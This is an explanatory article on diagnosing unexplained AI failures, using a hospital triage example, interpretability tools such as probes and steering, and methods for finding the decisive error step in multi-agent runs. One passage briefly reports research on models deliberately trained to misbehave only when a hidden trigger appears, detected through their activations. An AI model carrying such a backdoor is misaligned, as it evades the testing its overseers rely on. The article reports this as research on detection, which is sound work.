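# Unexplained AI failures and the decision to stop or continue a deployment

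## What does it mean to find the cause of an AI system's failure?

A deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system for real work. It includes the model and everything around it, from its instructions to the people who act on its output. A failure is an output or action that falls short of what the organisation deployed the system to do. Engineers can usually find out why ordinary software failed, but they often cannot work out why an AI system produced a given output, a problem researchers call opacity. The people in charge must then decide whether to keep using a system that has failed for reasons nobody can explain.

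Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort patients' messages as urgent or routine. Nurses answer the urgent ones at once and the routine ones within a day or two. After some weeks, a nurse finds urgent messages in the routine pile.

The hospital is invented, but researchers have studied this task. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen tools on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. GPT-5.5, a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text), missed 112 of the 165, although it was instructed to err towards raising the alarm.

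### Where the fault could lie

At least seven layers of the hospital's deployment could account for a missed message.

| Layer | What it is | How it could hide an urgent message |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Few of them use patients' everyday language |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced | They link a casual tone with low urgency |
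| Prompt | The hospital's standing instructions to the model | Its definition of "urgent" leaves out mental-health crises |
| Retrieved documents | Material that the software looks up and adds to the prompt | A triage guideline is out of date |
| Serving software | The programs and machines that run the model | A length limit cuts off the end of a long message |
| User | The patient who writes | The chest pain comes in the last line of a question about a bill |
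| Workflow | What staff do with the output | Nobody opens the routine pile at weekends |

The cause of a failure often lies outside the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source language models, attributes the great majority of 431 crashes to the user's own environment or configuration. In 20 cases the cause stayed unknown. Crashes are also obvious, whereas a message sorted into the wrong pile looks like any other output. Automatic diagnosis of the serving layer, the software that runs the model, is only partly reliable. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) tested existing diagnostic tools on this kind of software, using deliberately planted faults so that the correct diagnosis was known. The results were promising, but the tools sometimes identified the wrong component or missed the fault.

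An eighth possible cause lies outside the deployment, in how failure is measured. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering test on which several models failed the same items. The marking was at fault, and after the IBM team re-examined the reference answers and reworked the automated marking, one model's correctness score rose from 0.74 to 0.90. Urgency is also a matter of judgement. The three physicians who labelled each message for Basu and colleagues agreed well but not perfectly (0.82, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

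### Written code, trained models and opacity

A programmer could write the hospital's sorting program by hand. One line might mark a message as urgent if it contains the words "chest pain". If a patient writes "my chest is killing me" and the program doesn't mark the message as urgent, an engineer can read the code, see that no line covers the phrase, and add one.

A trained model has no such line of code. Engineers choose its general design and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Anyone who has the weights can write out all the billions of multiplications that led to the label "routine" and still not know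 why the model produced it.

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three sources: companies and governments keep their systems secret, most people lack the skill to read code, and machine learning works at a scale and with a kind of mathematics that does not match human reasoning, even an expert's.

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what an expert with full access could still fail to know. Creel's answer distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

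- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one particular run, with its actual data and hardware.

Having one of these does not guarantee having another. Creel gives the example of a telescope on a high-altitude balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. This fault is visible only at the level of the run, not in the code. The hospital's equivalent is the message that lost its last line on the way to the model. Written code can also be opaque. Scientists found errors in two standard cosmology programs only when they compared the programs' results.

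Which evidence is missing depends on who is investigating. A hospital typically buys access to a model through an API, a connection over which its software sends text and gets text back. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) points out that such a buyer has no access to the model's internals, and that vendors have strong commercial reasons to keep it that way. Because of this secrecy, the hospital cannot examine the weights or the training data, and probably cannot get details of what the vendor's machines did on the day of the failure. It does have its own prompt, the documents it retrieves, its logs and what its nurses remember.

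The developer has the weights and can trace a run number by number, but even the developer lacks functional transparency. Creel notes that in all but the smallest networks, a full trace leaves it unclear why the network classified an input as it did, or how much each artificial neuron contributed. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why models behave as they do, has only partly solved this problem. The developer is also badly placed to know what happened to a message after the assistant sorted it, so some failures need evidence from both parties.

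Asking the assistant why it chose "routine" does not solve the problem. It will produce a fluent, structured justification. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, most users cannot tell such a justification from genuine reasoning.

### What counts as a cause

In the sense that matters for a failing deployment, a cause is something that, if changed while everything else was held fixed, would have prevented the failure or made it less likely. This is a version of the interventionist account of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains in detail. The account's central idea is a "surgical" change, which alters one thing and leaves everything else alone to show whether the outcome changes.

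Surgery differs from observation. Suppose the assistant misses more urgent messages at night. The night-time servers may be at fault, or patients may write differently at two in the morning. The correlation is the same in both cases, but moving the same messages to the daytime servers would help only in the first. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator. Let Y be 1 when the assistant misses an urgent message and 0 when it does not, and let X be the layer under suspicion. The effect of switching X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, is then the difference between two expected values:

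E[Y | do(X = x), B] − E[Y | do(X = x′), B]

Basu and colleagues ran roughly this experiment on the retrieval layer. They gave each language model the same messages with and without eight similar, already labelled examples, and left the weights unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 116 of the 165 hazards without the examples and 129 with them. Retrieval thus raised the miss rate by about eight percentage points, though the margins of error overlap. On a separate set of messages scripted by physicians, adding the examples cut the misses from 5 out of 27 to none. The effect of retrieval therefore depends on the background B, since it prevented failures on scripted messages and probably caused some on real ones. Retrieval also doesn't explain most of the failure, because the model still missed 116 hazards without the examples.

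Clean interventions are harder than they look. The philosopher James Woodward gives four conditions, and a hospital that wanted to test its prompt could break any of them:

1. The intervention alone must set the new value. If another piece of software rewrites the prompt on its way to the model, it does not.
2. It must not reach the outcome by another route. Nurses who hear about the new prompt may start checking the routine pile more carefully.
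3. It must not share a cause with the outcome. A team that changes prompts only in quiet weeks will see fewer misses whatever the prompt contains.
4. It must leave the other causes as they were. If the vendor updates the model on the same day, the comparison is worthless.

Basu and colleagues note this kind of problem in their own study. Only the simpler classifiers had been trained on local messages, so comparing them with the language models can't separate the effect of the type of tool from the effect of that training.

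On this account, omissions count as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gardener who fails to water a plant, and the nurse who does not open the routine pile is a similar case. So a single failure normally has several causes. A better prompt might have caught the message, and so might a Saturday shift. "The cause" is then a loose phrase, and which cause people pursue depends largely on what they can change.

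### Locating, explaining, repairing

People who ask for the cause of a failure may want to locate that cause, explain how it produces the failure, or repair it. In practice, doing one of these does not always achieve the others.

Shbita and colleagues found and fixed a fault in an IBM model without explaining the model's internals. The model was bad at filling in missing stretches of code, and much of its output was right except for the indentation. The team found that the training examples were made by cutting code at logical boundaries, so the missing middle sections rarely contained any indentation. When they cut the code at random points instead and retrained the model, its success rate on single-line gaps rose from 0.15 to 0.72.

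Finding the cause of a failure does not guarantee a full repair. The same team had a model that wrote correct database queries about 20 per cent of the time, and better prompts raised that to only 27 per cent. They then added the test questions to the training data to check whether the model could do the task at all. Accuracy reached 96 per cent, which suggested that the model had lacked relevant training examples. But retraining it on other examples raised accuracy to only about 60 per cent.

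A complete explanation of a failure can still be of little help. One tool that Basu and colleagues tested was a set of hand-written keyword rules, which anybody can read. It caught 10 of the 165 hazards. It missed each of the other 155 because no rule matched the message, but it is far from obvious that adding rules would ever bring the tool up to standard.

A failure can also be fixed before anyone finds its cause. A hospital that restores last month's version of everything may stop the misses without learning which changes caused them.

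### Ways to stop

"Stopping" a deployment can mean four things. A *pause* turns the assistant off temporarily while nurses sort the inbox themselves. A *rollback* returns to an earlier version, which helps only if that version was better and is still available. A *restriction* limits the system to some of its current uses. *Abandonment* means permanently stopping work on the system or use of it.

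Restricting an AI system can reduce its benefit more than it seems to. Basu and colleagues found no tool or combination of tools fit to sort messages without a clinician. Two arrangements met their target on condition that clinicians reviewed every flagged message, but this would save clinicians little reading because most messages were flagged. A simple statistical classifier with a low alarm threshold caught 85.5 per cent of the hazards and flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. A scheme that flagged any message on which two or more tools raised an alarm caught 93.9 per cent and flagged 878 of every 1,000. The 244 messages it left unflagged still contained ten hazards, a rate of 4.1 per cent, or half the rate in the inbox as a whole.

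### The argument from an unknown cause

Opacity seems to support a general argument about all such decisions:

1. When an AI system fails, nobody can find the cause.
2. If nobody can find the cause, nobody knows whether the failure can be repaired.
3. Whether to continue the deployment or stop it depends on whether the failure can be repaired.
4. So no result, however bad, settles that the system should be stopped.

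Whether the first step is true depends on what "finding the cause" means. If it means explaining what the weights are doing, the first step is often true, but the second looks weak, because Shbita and colleagues made large repairs without any such explanation. If it means finding something that makes the failure rarer when changed, the second step is more plausible, but the first is false in many cases. The argument works only if both steps are true under the same meaning. Its defender can reply that Shbita's team at IBM had the training data and tests with clear results. A hospital that rents its model has no access to the training data, and it may learn of a missed emergency weeks later or never. Both steps may well be true for such a hospital.

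The third step is just as disputable. It has to mean that the decision always depends on whether the system can be repaired. If that is only one consideration among several, a bad enough record could outweigh it, and some would say that a hospital can decide in advance how many missed emergencies it will accept, whatever their cause. The step is most persuasive about abandoning the system permanently, which would be a waste if one more sentence in the prompt would have fixed it. It is least persuasive about a pause, which the hospital can reverse and which gives staff time to look for the fault while nurses read the messages. If the step were right, not knowing the cause would also prevent any result from settling that the hospital should continue.

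## How well can interpretability tools locate the cause inside a model?

A model's developer, or anyone who downloads an open model, can trace every number computed in a failed run, but it is hard to work out from those numbers what caused the failure. Researchers have built many tools for this, and in 2026 several teams tried them on realistic failures, including missed medical emergencies.

### Five kinds of tool

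A language model cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activation*. The activation passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and contains units called *neurons*. Heads and blocks add their results to the activation instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, 3,584 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens.

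Researchers mainly use five kinds of tool on these numbers:

- *Input attribution* divides responsibility for an output among the input tokens. The result is a heatmap of the text, with positive scores for tokens that pushed the model towards its answer and negative scores for tokens that pushed against it.
- A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability: P(hazard | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it.
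- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Its training rewards it for rebuilding the activation accurately and for using few features. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.
- *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another, for example from a run that succeeded into a run that failed. If the output changes, the copied activation makes a difference.
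- *Steering* adds a chosen direction v to the activation while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. One common way to find v is to subtract the average activation on failures from the average activation on successes.

Probes and autoencoders only describe what happened in a run. To show that something inside the model caused the failure, meaning that changing it would have made the failure less likely, researchers have to change it. They can do this by patching, steering, or switching off a feature that an autoencoder has found.

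### Faults that nobody suspects

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a problem they called *underspecification*, in which repeating the same training procedure from a different random starting point can produce models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. Engineers can't tell from the score which patterns in the data a model relies on. Some of those patterns may be accidents of the training data that do not hold elsewhere, such as at a different hospital.

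Explanation tools should help locate the cause of a failure by showing what the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models on X-rays and dog photographs, marking every training image of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the mark to new images switched its answer to the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore knew in advance what a correct explanation would show.

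Heatmaps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and fed the model images that contained them, but they did much worse with the blur. On images without the tag, stripes or blur, which may be all an unsuspecting engineer examines, the explanations gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong. Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it.

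The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a model for use. Those who saw only the predictions of a faulty model gave it a median of 4. Those who saw explanations but had no warning about possible faults gave it a median of 3, the undecided midpoint, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Even among people who were warned, only concept activation explanations led them to reject the model, with a median of 2. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has to name beforehand.

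These were image models, and the tools are older than the ones researchers now use on language models. But the need to suspect a particular cause first is not limited to image models. A developer who already believes that casual language lowers the urgency score can design a test for it. If the real cause is something nobody has thought of, such as the length of the message, a heatmap may show it without anyone recognising it.

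### A correlate that was not a cause

Autoencoders may let researchers search for a cause without guessing it in advance. A researcher can use one to extract thousands of features from a model, then look for those that differ most between failed and successful runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried this on GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million weights. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It got 239 of 300 right. Of 24,576 features, the one most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones.

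The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which John handed over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. One possible explanation is that the word set off a feature for encryption, which then interfered with the choice of name. If so, switching the feature off should have raised accuracy, but when the researchers did this and reran the 45 sentences, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. They then repeated the whole procedure with five different random seeds. The trouble with "the keys" appeared every time, but the encryption feature ranked first only once.

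The experiment found a cause in the input, but what happens inside the model remains unknown. The object in each sentence was chosen at random, so comparing "the keys" with "a book" is close to a clean intervention, and most of the failures disappear when the keys are replaced. Several other features tracked failure almost as closely as the one tested, so the word "keys" may have affected the output by another route. An investigator who stopped at the correlation would have had an explanation that was easy to understand and had overwhelming statistical support, but that failed its first real test.

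### Correcting missed emergencies from the inside

In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues, who also tested triage tools on messages from Medicaid patients, tried to repair triage models by changing their activations. They used 400 short cases, half of them vignettes by a physician and half real patient messages. Physicians labelled 144 of the cases as containing a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of these, or 45 per cent, and Steerling-8B detected 51. Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which people can inspect and adjust.

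A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases far better than the model's answers did. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 98.2 per cent, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes nearly all the information needed to recognise the hazards but fails to use it in its answers, and they put this gap at 53 percentage points.

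The gap is probably real but smaller than that. AUROC measures how often the probe scores a hazard above a harmless case, whereas 45 per cent is the share of hazards Qwen detected, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The probe may also have learned to tell where a case came from. The physician's vignettes supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages supplied 188 of the 256 harmless cases, so a probe that recognised only the source would reach an AUROC of about 83 per cent. The probe also scored 96 per cent at the lowest layer, which suggests that much of the signal lies in the wording of the cases and needs little processing by the model. Finally, the program that marked the answers looked for set phrases such as "call your doctor". When the team made it recognise more ways of recommending urgent action, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent.

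The team tried four methods to correct the output. In Steerling-8B, they overwrote the activity of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and held the 20 features most associated with hazards at the level typical of correct detections. For activation patching, they added the average difference between activations on detected and missed hazards at layer 22. For steering, they did the same at layer 23. They counted both the wrong answers each method corrected and the right answers it spoiled, because corrections are of little use if the method also introduces errors.

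| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, standard strength | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Activation patching, high strength | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering, standard strength | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
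| Steering, high strength | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The figures for concept steering cover only the physician's vignettes. The choice of concepts made no apparent difference: switching off random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards and broke 29 correct detections, about the same result as with the chosen concepts. At standard strength, steering did no better than adding a random direction, which corrected seven and broke seven. At greater strength, the chosen direction did better than a random one, but the team ran out of computing time before making that comparison at the highest setting.

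The best result in the table would raise Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards. The model would still miss 64, too many for a hospital to consider it repaired. The comparison also leaves out harmless messages, so it does not show how many false alarms the steering would have added. Some of the corrections may only be changes in phrasing, because the more lenient marking program counted many of the "missed" hazards as detected.

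The autoencoder's result of zero is weak evidence against the tool. The team trained it on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features per token, which is not very sparse. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, and they accept that a better autoencoder might isolate the hazard features better. The team's versions of patching and steering are the same operation one layer apart, so the comparison covers three methods rather than four. All of them act on a finished model while it runs. Retraining the model on cases it had missed might work better, as it did for the IBM team that retrained its model to fill in code.

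One of the team's suggestions is to leave the model's answer unchanged and use the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. If the probe remains accurate on ordinary messages, this could catch many of the missed emergencies, but it would not correct or explain the model's errors.

### Why the search for one faulty part can fail

Steering has worked much better on a different failure. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often using tools. The agent used Qwen 2.5 7B for 300 tasks on live websites. At each step it had to pick an action from a list of those available on the page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list, and the researchers call these hallucinated. For example, when asked to find a particular Tesla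 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, the agent tried to type into a search box that was not among its options.

A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these hallucinations before the agent had produced a word, with an AUROC of 80 per cent. The researchers then used a similar probe's weights as a steering direction at the point where the agent starts to name its target. This corrected 85.4 per cent of the hallucinated actions but turned 7 per cent of the valid ones into hallucinations. If 326 of 1,000 actions were hallucinated, steering at those rates would leave about 95 wrong. At double the strength, steering corrected nothing and broke 97 per cent of the valid actions.

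This bears on the second step of the argument from an unknown cause, which says that nobody can know whether a failure is repairable without finding its cause. The researchers could not explain the hallucinations, but they applied a correction. By counting what it fixed and what it broke, they learned a good deal about how far the failure could be repaired.

However, the finding did not fully carry over to a different prompt format. The original prompt listed the available actions in JSON, a standard data format, and steering corrected 85.4 per cent of hallucinations. When the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead, the same steering direction corrected 58.1 per cent. The tests probably covered only a few dozen hallucinated actions each, since the published rates are all multiples of 1/41 before the change and of 1/31 after it, but the drop appeared at all three steering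 strengths tested. The direction evidently captured something about the prompt's layout as well as about hallucination.

In a deployment, that kind of loss could pass unnoticed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of models' internal computations), points out that no error message appears when a steering direction stops working. A hospital's software supplier could change the template for patients' messages and weaken the correction without anybody knowing.

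Successful steering also does not show which parts of the model produce the failure. To find them, Aghzal and colleagues amplified each feed-forward block tenfold and added random noise to each attention head, one at a time. Adding noise to most heads made little difference. Amplifying certain blocks did push the agent into invalid actions, but these were strings of gibberish, unlike the natural failures, which were plausible names for buttons that the page did not have. The researchers then adjusted parts in groups. Their best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9 per cent of the hallucinations and broke 2.4 per cent of the valid actions.

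A failure can have a cause inside the model without any part being faulty. Suppose a hallucinated action scores 3 points higher than the best valid one. Twenty parts of the model each add 0.5 to its lead, and the rest of the model subtracts 7. Switching off any one of the twenty cuts the lead to 2.5, so the agent still makes the same mistake. A search that tests one part at a time would not identify any of them as a cause. Switching off seven together would reverse the outcome, but the same parts also contribute to actions that the agent gets right, so a change large enough to fix the failure tends to break some of those too. One of the combinations in the experiment corrected 5.9 per cent of the hallucinations and broke 27.6 per cent of the valid actions.

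Patching showed that the list of available actions had far more influence on one common hallucination, a non-existent "Search" element, than the task description did, but it did not show what about the list was to blame. The agent's sources of information can also substitute for one another. When the researchers scrambled the list in steps where the agent had chosen validly, the agent often made the same choice anyway. In half of those steps, it had used the same target before and could recover it from the record of its own actions. Removing one source therefore changes nothing as long as the other remains, even though both carry the information.

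Patching works best with two runs that differ in only one respect, and such pairs are rare with agents. The researchers tried to create them by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen. Only 38 per cent of the deletions led to a hallucination. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs just 28 per cent of the time, because by then the two runs were on different parts of the website. Finding the faulty step in a long run is a separate problem with its own methods.

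### Comparing the wrong token with the right one

The shortage of good comparisons also limits work on ordinary text. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures by small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series on four standard tests. For each failure they wanted to know why the model had preferred a wrong token to a right one. They measured that preference as the difference between two logits:

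Δℓ = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right) = h · (u_wrong − u_right)

Here h is the activation after the last layer, and u_wrong and u_right are the fixed lists of numbers that turn h into the logits of the two tokens. Subtracting one logit from the other removes whatever raised both equally, such as evidence that some noun should come next, and keeps what favoured one token over the other. When Δℓ is 1, the model gives the wrong token about 2.7 times the probability of the right one. An attribution method then works backwards through the layers and divides Δℓ among the input tokens.

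The calculation requires the earliest token at which the answer went wrong and a replacement that leads to a correct answer when put in the same place. At least two of four language models had to agree on the original token, and a person had to confirm it. Δℓ also had to exceed 1. Most failures did not meet these conditions.

| Test | Kind of task | Failures | Share with a clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
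| GAIA2 | Agent tasks with long inputs | 300 | 17.0% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |

The shares depend on a deliberately strict rule, which Tan and colleagues note could be relaxed. The rule picks out failures that come down to one token the model could have got right. The other failures include cases in which the model lacked the ability to recover, and cases with several plausible candidates for the wrong token or none. They may also include errors that build up gradually, which the method cannot yet handle.

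When a clean comparison existed, the heatmap alone revealed a recognisable pattern in most cases on every test except MATH. Usually the model had given too little weight to tokens that mattered. For example, one prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model used one. Its heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, whereas it had in a larger model from the same series. Mathematical errors were harder to explain. In one case, a model had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The team thinks that explaining this error may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

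The heatmaps can also help developers fix a failure. Hiding the most influential tokens, about two on average, was enough to steer the model away from the wrong token. A developer who knows which words in a prompt cause the error can rewrite them and test the result without understanding anything more about the model.

Triage should be one of the easier applications because the assistant's answer is a single word and the alternative to "routine" is obvious. Once a nurse had noticed that a label was wrong, somebody with access to the model's weights could investigate which words in the message favoured "routine" over "urgent".

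### Signs that models are more readable than they seemed

Locating a cause is difficult partly because researchers have lacked good units to examine. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron, the obvious candidate, had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to find better units, but an autoencoder is an approximate copy of part of the model. Barez and colleagues warn that it may rebuild an activation by a different route from the one the model takes, and may contain features that the model lacks. The model may therefore have a fault even if a search of the autoencoder finds nothing wrong.

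The early assessment of neurons now looks too pessimistic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in feed-forward blocks describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used this finding to build a method that traces circuits (groups of connected parts that together produce an output) through the neurons. By working with neurons, engineers can examine the model itself without training a new autoencoder for each model.

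The finding also qualifies the result on web agents. Aghzal and colleagues adjusted attention heads and entire feed-forward blocks. Such a test could miss a modest number of neurons scattered over many layers, because changing a whole block also disturbs thousands of other neurons. A search at the level of neurons might therefore succeed where theirs failed, but somebody would still have to find a change to those neurons that corrects hallucinations and leaves valid actions alone.

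Researchers have already repaired some faults after locating them. Barez and colleagues describe a family of methods for editing facts in a model. The researcher runs the model with noise in its input, restores the clean activations one block at a time, and sees which block brings back the original answer. The researcher then replaces the fact by making a small change to that block's weights. Early versions substantially damaged the model's other abilities, but more recent ones have largely reduced this damage.

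Examining a model's internals can also reveal faults that behavioural tests miss. The survey cites work on models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. The models' activations revealed this behaviour, which standard tests had not exposed. But when researchers have given interpretability tools to AI agents auditing other models, the tools have shown no clear advantage over questioning the model and studying its answers.

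In the successful cases, as with the hospital tag in the X-rays, researchers knew what kind of fault they were looking for, such as a particular wrong fact or a planted trigger, and could check whether they had found it. People investigating an unexplained failure in a working deployment rarely have that advantage.

### From small models to the largest

All of the detailed language-model experiments described here used small models. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. Tan and colleagues used models below 8 billion because of computing costs, and the models in the triage and web-agent studies have between 7 and 8.4 billion. The largest commercial models have far more. The numbers reported here may be different for those models, and it is not obvious whether they would be higher or lower.

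Larger models may well be easier to diagnose in some respects. Tan and colleagues took prompts on which the smallest Qwen3 model had failed to follow instructions and gave them to bigger Qwen3 models. Most of the failures disappeared, and the heatmaps showed the instructions having more influence on the choice of token, which is a sensible explanation for the improvement. But better attention to instructions did not fix the failures that remain in a large model, so these could be harder to explain.

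The amount of computation required is a clearer obstacle. Barez and colleagues report that training an advanced tool related to the sparse autoencoder can already take thousands of hours on specialised processors for a model with 9 billion weights, and they consider it intractable for the largest models for now. Tools that need less computation, such as probes, do scale, but they give less detail. Developers of large models can therefore examine only part of a model, and readers can easily mistake a finding of no fault in that part for a finding about the whole model. The survey recommends that such reports state what fraction of the model's computation the analysis covered.

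Even a thorough analysis of a tiny network can be wrong or incomplete. The survey's example is small networks trained to do a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, one team worked out how the networks did it. In 2024, another team argued that this account was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both accounts had left something out. Each account fitted the evidence available at the time.

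Interpretability researchers are themselves cautious about how useful their tools are in practice. Much of the research assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption Barez and colleagues call largely untested. They expect the tools to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, but advise developers to use them alongside such tests and never to treat their results as sufficient evidence. A developer who tells a hospital that the fault in its triage model has been found should therefore be able to show how many missed emergencies the correction prevents, how many good answers it spoils, and whether it still works on next month's messages.

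## Can the faulty step be found when an AI agent fails?

An agent can take dozens of steps between its first mistake and any visible harm. Many agents also work in teams, where one model might plan the task, another search for information and a third carry out the actions. Developers usually have a log of the whole run, but the damage often became inevitable at an earlier step than the one that caused it directly.

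### The damage and the decisive error

Suppose a hospital uses two agents to manage appointments. A records agent looks up patients, and a booking agent changes the calendar. A patient called Anna Smith writes that she has recovered and wants to cancel her Tuesday appointment.

1. The records agent reads the message.
2. It searches for "Anna Smith", finds two patients and opens the wrong one's record.
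3. It sends the booking agent that patient's number and the time of her appointment, which is also on Tuesday.
4. The booking agent cancels the appointment, and somebody on the waiting list takes the slot.
5. The booking agent writes to the first Anna Smith to confirm the cancellation.

Step 4 caused the damage, but the booking agent only carried out the request it received. Step 2 had already made the damage almost inevitable, because no later step checked the record against the sender of the message.

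Researchers call step 2 the *decisive error step*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it formally. Take a failed run with T steps, and let τ(t) be the run that follows if someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one, keeps everything before it and lets the agents continue. Let Z be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The decisive error step is then

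t* = min { t ∈ {1, …, T} : Z(τ(t)) = 1 }

In the hospital's run, step 1 contains no mistake. Correcting step 2, 3 or 4 would save the appointment, and step 2 is the earliest of these, so t* = 2.

*Failure as a Process*, a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, also marks when the error in each run becomes irreversible and when failure can first be observed. The hospital's error becomes irreversible at step 4, but it may go unnoticed until the second Anna Smith arrives for an appointment that no longer exists.

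Applying the definition takes judgement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the rule that if a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake and misses it, the missed check is the decisive error. If the hospital had told the booking agent to compare dates of birth before cancelling, this rule would move the decisive error from step 2 to step 4.

Some failures have no decisive step, meaning one that put success out of reach. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for such a step in 596 failures by customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, and could confirm one in only 66. Most of the agents had stopped while they could still have finished the task. By convention, the faulty step in such a run is the point where the agent gave up, which is close to the end. Always picking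 the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their tests, but it did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive step. A method can thus score highly without being able to find decisive steps, and learning that an agent went wrong when it gave up gives a developer little information.

### From 14 to 47 per cent

In May 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and the researchers tested how well language models could identify both from the logs. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

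By November 2026, the best accuracy in finding the faulty step had risen to 46.7 per cent. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached this figure by reorganising the log before a model reads it. The software works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. The model then receives the linked steps in detail and the rest of the run in outline. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method found the right step in 46.2 per cent of runs and the right agent in 69.6 per cent. When the same model received the whole log at once, it found the step in 28.3 per cent of all runs, but in only two of the 58 from hand-built systems, whose runs average 52 steps.

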